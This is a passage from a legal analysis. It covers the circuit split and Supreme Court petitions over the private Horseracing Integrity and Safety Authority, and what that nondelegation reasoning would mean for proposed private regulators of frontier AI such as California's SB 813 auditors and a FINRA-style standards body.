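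The Sixth Circuit emphasized that both agencies can rewrite the private body's rules and review its disciplinary decisions afresh. Sutton cited rulings going back to 1952 in favor of FINRA or similar bodies. Duncan read those cases more narrowly, saying that they mostly concerned the SEC's control over rules and that none addressed a private nondelegation challenge to executive power. He expressed no opinion on whether FINRA's own enforcement role is constitutional.

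### The remand and two readings of one opinion

By the fall of 2024, the circuits disagreed clearly enough that the FTC and the Authority both asked the Supreme Court to hear one of the three horseracing cases. The Court instead held the petitions while it decided *Consumers' Research*, then sent all three cases back on June 30, 2025.

The order, known as a GVR for "grant, vacate and remand", did not decide the merits or favor either side. The Court vacated the two judgments that had upheld the enforcement provisions and the one that had struck them down. Each appeals court was free to reach the same result again, and the Sixth and Fifth Circuits both did.

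In *Oklahoma II*, Sutton relied on two reasons the Supreme Court had given for finding the telephone fund's Administrator subordinate. The Administrator had to follow the agency's rules, and anyone its actions harmed could ask the agency for a fresh review. The Authority is in the same position with the FTC. Sutton also described *Consumers' Research* as holding that an agency may delegate "enforcement authority" to a subordinate private body. That is a broad reading, because the Supreme Court described the Administrator's role as advisory.

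In *Horsemen's III*, Duncan relied on a different part of the *Consumers' Research* opinion. The Administrator's financial projections in that case had no legal or practical effect until the agency adopted them, while a search or a charge affects people immediately. He concluded that the decision "only reinforces" the Fifth Circuit's earlier ruling.

The opinion supports both arguments because the Administrator had both features. The Authority's enforcement of its rules is subject only to later review. Duncan's reading fits the facts of *Consumers' Research* more closely, but that case did not involve a private body that investigates and punishes people, so it does not settle the question.

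### The petitions before the Supreme Court

Oklahoma, West Virginia, Louisiana and their allies are asking the Supreme Court to review and reverse *Oklahoma II*. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Drummond, West et al., No. 25-1325) challenges the Authority's role in both rulemaking and enforcement. They object that the Sixth Circuit upheld the Act on "conjecture" about what the FTC might do after the Authority had already acted.

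The federal government agrees that the Court should settle the enforcement question, but it prefers a different case. In its response of August 28, 2026 (Sauer et al.), the government asks the Court to hold the states' petition and grant two petitions from *Horsemen's III*. The Authority filed the first, No. 26-199, on August 10, and the government filed the second, No. 26-201, on August 14. The government argues that those petitions would let the justices review the only appeals court decision to strike down the enforcement provisions. It also sees no reason to revisit rulemaking, on which the appeals courts agree.

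Gulf Coast Racing has filed another petition, No. 26-332, to revive its claim that the Appointments Clause applies to the Authority, according to the docket tracker Supreme Court Report. The Supreme Court did not grant or deny any of the four petitions in its *Order List* (2026) for October 13 or its list for November 9.

The Eighth Circuit had still not issued a new decision in *Walmsley* when the government filed its August response. After the Fifth Circuit's June ruling, the Authority told Daily Racing Form that the result was "expected" and that it would continue its work while it waited for the Supreme Court.

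## What the rulings would mean for a private AI regulator

Congress's arrangement for regulating horseracing resembles a leading proposal for regulating frontier AI, the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters of that proposal usually cite FINRA as the example to follow, but the horseracing cases are a more recent test of how much power a private regulator can hold. Neither appeals court considered AI, so applying their reasoning to it is inference.

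### Proposals for private AI oversight

California already has a law on private AI auditors, but it does not require developers to hire them or let the auditors fine anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency sets the criteria for designation and can suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. Auditors may charge the developers they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

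Earlier versions gave a private certificate much more legal weight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), describes the March 2025 version as granting immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the bill offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. These changes removed most of the private delegation problem, because a court now decides how much weight to give the audit.

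CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the outlet she sees the framework as a first step toward more audits being required or expected. The auditors' powers would matter much more if a later law required audits.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a compulsory system called regulatory markets, which has not been adopted in full. The government would set the outcomes it wants and require AI developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Developers could choose among competing regulators, each with its own detailed requirements. The government would check the regulators' results and could take away their licenses. It would also have to decide which penalties regulators could impose on developers,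 and whether the system is constitutional would depend largely on that decision.

The closest federal counterpart to the Authority is the Standards Body that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier and develop safety tests with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wants federal oversight of the body, but he does not propose fines or subpoenas or explain when the government could overrule it.

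Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, but the article left the SEC's exact role unclear. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to see a body operating before the end of 2026. The administration's draft executive order has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An executive order could organize voluntary testing, but a private body would need an act of Congress to get powers like the Authority's.

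The commitments companies have made are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment with the White House that focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path toward a self-regulation standard but thinks it leaves other questions open.

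A new federal task force could still recommend something stronger. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports on the choice of its leader, a former SEC chair. The task force first met on October 16 and has 120 days to work, according to 杨's *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The FTC chair leads the task force's enforcement committee.

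### A hypothetical AI statute

If Congress copied the amended Horseracing Act for frontier AI developers, a private nonprofit (the Board) would write and enforce the rules. A federal agency would approve the rules, could rewrite them, and would review penalties after the Board imposed them. The Board could demand records, fine developers and go to court without asking the agency first.

| The Board's action | Likely result under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning | Likely result under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning |
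|---|---|---|
| Requires safety tests before release | Valid | Valid |
| Demands internal records | Invalid | Survives a facial challenge, but a developer could contest a particular demand |
| Fines a developer | Invalid | Valid in at least some cases, because the agency can review the fine afresh |
| Sues to block a release | Invalid | Undecided, and open to challenge once the Board sues |

Both courts would probably accept the testing rule because the agency could replace it. But updating the tests quickly would be difficult. Hassabis suggests doing so perhaps every quarter, while the Horseracing Act requires publication, public comment and FTC approval for each rule change. Congress could let the Board revise its tests without the agency's approval. But if developers had to pass them before releasing a model, this would bring back the flaw the Fifth Circuit found in 2022, when the FTC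 could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. The agency might instead approve the list of risks to test for and the passing scores, and leave the individual test questions to the Board.

Someone would also have to decide whether a model had passed. If a failing result kept the model off the market, the Board would not need to sue to block it. Judge Duncan's reasoning in the Fifth Circuit would probably treat this as enforcement, since a private decision would bind the developer immediately. Chief Judge Sutton's reasoning in the Sixth Circuit is more likely to allow this if the agency could review the result and lift the block during the review. If a delay threatened to put a small developer out of business, the 2024 *Alpine Securities* ruling, which stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before SEC review, would support a challenge.

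A demand for records raises a different problem, because later review cannot undo the disclosure to the Board. The records might include security plans or details of how a company trained its model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become a prime target for espionage. A developer therefore has more to lose from a badly judged demand than most racing stables do. The two courts would disagree again about whether the agency could adopt a rule requiring the Board to get its permission before demanding records.

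The Sixth Circuit's approach is strongest for the fine. If a developer missed a filing deadline, the Board might not need to search anything or question anyone, and the agency could reconsider the whole matter. Duncan's objections would still apply, but the practical harm would be smaller than in the other examples because the agency could order a refund.

A suit by the Board to block a release would raise the problem Duncan identified when he relied on a 1976 Supreme Court opinion, which calls a lawsuit "the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law" and entrusts it to the President. A judge would have to approve any injunction, but the Board would still choose whom to sue and when. The Sixth Circuit left open whether such suits are valid, but a court would find that question much harder to leave open if the Board had just asked it to stop a product launch.

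Where the lawsuit is filed could also matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. That court has not ruled on the Horseracing Act, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' decisions do not bind it. In 1982 it upheld the securities industry's version of self-regulation, but Duncan reads that case as concerning only the SEC's power over rules.

### Possible repairs and what they cost

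Supporters of a private body usually argue that the government lacks the staff and expertise to test frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations article supports part of this argument, finding that the relevant expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. If a legal fix requires the agency to build that expertise itself, there is less reason to have a private body.

Congress could require the agency's approval before the Board demands records or goes to court. The Authority proposed such a rule for horseracing in September 2025, but to satisfy Duncan, Congress would have to put the requirement in the statute and probably extend it to searches, charges and penalties. The agency might be able to manage the extra work, since only six companies signed the Joint Commitment, while the Authority has listed thousands of enforcement rulings. An official can also judge whether a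 demand for records is justified without knowing how to design a test for biological threats.

Under *Consumers' Research*, advance approval might satisfy the courts even if the agency nearly always agreed with the Board. But it would do little to protect developers if officials did not understand what they were approving.

Another fix is to let the agency enforce the rules itself, as the SEC can with brokers. This would help most if the Board was too lenient with a developer, and would do less to restrain an overzealous Board, which could still act first. It would also be expensive, because the agency would need its own investigators and people who can evaluate models. The national laboratories could supply some of that expertise, but the agency would still duplicate part of the Board's work.

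The agency could also have the power to withdraw the Board's recognition, which would take few staff to exercise. SB 813 includes a version of this power, and the SEC has it over FINRA. The threat is most believable when another organization can take over. One could under Hadfield and Clark's system of competing regulators, but a single national Board would have no replacement ready, and an agency might tolerate a poor regulator if the alternative was none. The power also would not give officials control over a particular search or charge, which was Duncan's main concern.

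The safest choice legally is to make the Board purely advisory. It would test models and recommend action, and the agency would issue demands, impose fines and bring suits. The Board's role would resemble that of the telephone fund's Administrator in *Consumers' Research*, although the Supreme Court described the Administrator's job as "just doing arithmetic", and deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release takes far more judgment. But the 1940 coal-price case suggests that private bodies may recommend policy too.

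An advisory Board would leave most of the technical work to the private sector, but the agency would still need enough experts to reject a bad recommendation, possibly within the 30 days before a release. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, a Roosevelt Institute essay on AI self-regulation, Steele (2026) uses financial regulation to argue for a similarly narrow role, in which private bodies supplement public oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and wants a federal agency that can block a release itself from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

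Advance approval written into the statute looks like the best trade-off among these options. It would answer most of Duncan's objections and require fewer experts than a second enforcement agency would. It still might not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, because Duncan never said how much control an agency must have.

### Where the comparison with horseracing weakens

The federal doctrine does not directly govern powers that a state grants, such as those in SB 813. State constitutions impose similar limits, as the Sixth Circuit noted, citing a 1997 Texas Supreme Court case about a foundation for eradicating the boll weevil. The Texas court weighed eight factors, including whether the private body had a financial interest in its decisions and whether it applied the law to particular people. California's courts would follow their own precedents. The federal guarantee of due process also binds the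 states, so a biased private regulator could be unconstitutional even if the state's delegation was valid.

Certification that developers are free to refuse may involve no government power. SB 813's audits and the Joint Commitment both seem to be voluntary in this sense. But officials can put pressure on developers without formally requiring anything. Claims Journal reports that export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June 2026, and that OpenAI made significant changes to another model at the government's request before releasing it. If officials used such powers against companies that refused a private review, a court might doubt that the review was voluntary. Horsemen also agree to the Authority's rules when they register, but they must register to take part in covered races.

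A few large AI developers might also dominate their regulator more easily than horsemen could. The horsemen's groups in the Texas case represent about 30,000 members, according to Duncan, while a handful of companies could provide most of an AI regulator's money and expertise. A regulator dominated in this way could still pass the subordination test, which depends on whether an agency can overrule the private body, regardless of who influences that body. The danger would be greatest if the regulator could restrain competition. Hassabis suggests that his Standards Body might coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. If large developers controlled the body and the slowdown bound their smaller rivals, the arrangement would closely resemble the one in *Carter Coal*, in which some coal producers set working hours for the rest.

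Congress could copy the Horseracing Act's ban on directors with a financial interest in the industry, but the ban would be harder to apply in AI, where many of the people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. The article proposes funding the writing of safety standards only with non-industry money and having the companies pay for shared testing equipment.
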